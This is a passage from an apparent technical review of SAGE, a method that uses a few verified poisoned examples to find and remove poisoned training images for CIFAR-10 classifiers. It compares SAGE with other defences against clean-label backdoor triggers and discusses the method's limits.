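*SAGE* turns this problem around by using known poisons as examples. Its default set on CIFAR-10 has 22 pictures: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. A network trained on CIFAR-100, a separate collection with 100 classes, computes features for these and for every other training picture. The estimated probability that a picture is poisoned is

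(sum of e^(τ · s) over the verified poisons) / (sum of e^(τ · s) over all verified pictures)

where s is the cosine similarity between the picture's features and those of the verified picture. The method removes the picture if the result is at least 50%.

Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.8 to both poisons, 0.7 to the two clean pictures of its own class and 0.3 to the other 18. With τ = 13, the result is 78%, and the picture is removed. With τ = 3.5, the result is 31%, and the picture is kept. *SAGE* gives τ as 13 in one table and 3.5 in another, for what appear to be the same settings. The choice of τ can therefore determine whether a picture is removed when poisons and clean pictures are similar.

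In the tests with 500 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, the method found at least 480 of them on average and removed no more than 2% of the training set. After this removal, the feature collision and bullseye polytope attacks never succeeded, and the gradient matching attack succeeded in at most one of 20 trials.

For gradient matching, the number of poisons found is better evidence for *SAGE* than the drop in the attack's success rate. With changes of up to 8/255, another defence found only 19 of the 500 poisons, yet the success rate fell from 75% to 10%. Accuracy on clean pictures also fell by about five points, although that defence had removed only 205 of 50,000 pictures. The retraining probably differed from the original training in some other way that weakened the attack, so cleaning alone does not explain the lower success rates.

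Clean-label triggers were harder to remove. In the next table, Wicked Oddities selects which pictures to poison and is used with three triggers. SPECTRE refines spectral signatures, and FLARE combines features from all layers. The middle columns give the trigger's success rate.

| Defence | Narcissus (optimised pattern) | Wicked Oddities, patch | Wicked Oddities, blended picture | Wicked Oddities, wave pattern | Accuracy on clean pictures |
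|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 89.7% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 94.5–95.2% |
| *SAGE* | 13.1% | 27.2% | 46.2% | 34.0% | 92.8–94.9% |
| Activation clustering | 4.3% | 89.2% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 90.2–94.7% |
| SPECTRE | 12.4% | 89.6% | 56.1% | 76.1% | 90.5–94.3% |
| FLARE | 4.5% | 7.0% | 10.2% | 7.2% | 45.9–55.1% |

Activation clustering worked well against one trigger and had almost no effect on the other three. FLARE stopped all four but left a network that misclassified about half of the clean pictures. *SAGE* was the only one of these defences that both weakened every trigger considerably and kept accuracy high, although the blended-picture trigger still worked almost half of the time.

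The method relies on the unknown poisons resembling the known ones. An attacker could make the poisons more varied, though each would then be somewhat less effective, and *SAGE* leaves testing this to future work. On Tiny ImageNet, the method found only 126 of 250 poisons. The clean examples also have to cover all the classes. When the researchers picked them at random, the method wrongly removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean pictures instead of about 200.

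Somebody must also find the first two poisons. If 1% of the pictures are clean-label poisons and inspectors do as well as Zeng and colleagues' annotators, they would have to check at least 1,400 pictures to find two. They would also wrongly flag about 130 clean pictures, and someone would then have to identify the two actual poisons among the roughly 132 flagged. *SAGE* leaves this to slower forensic work, such as an investigation after an attack has succeeded.
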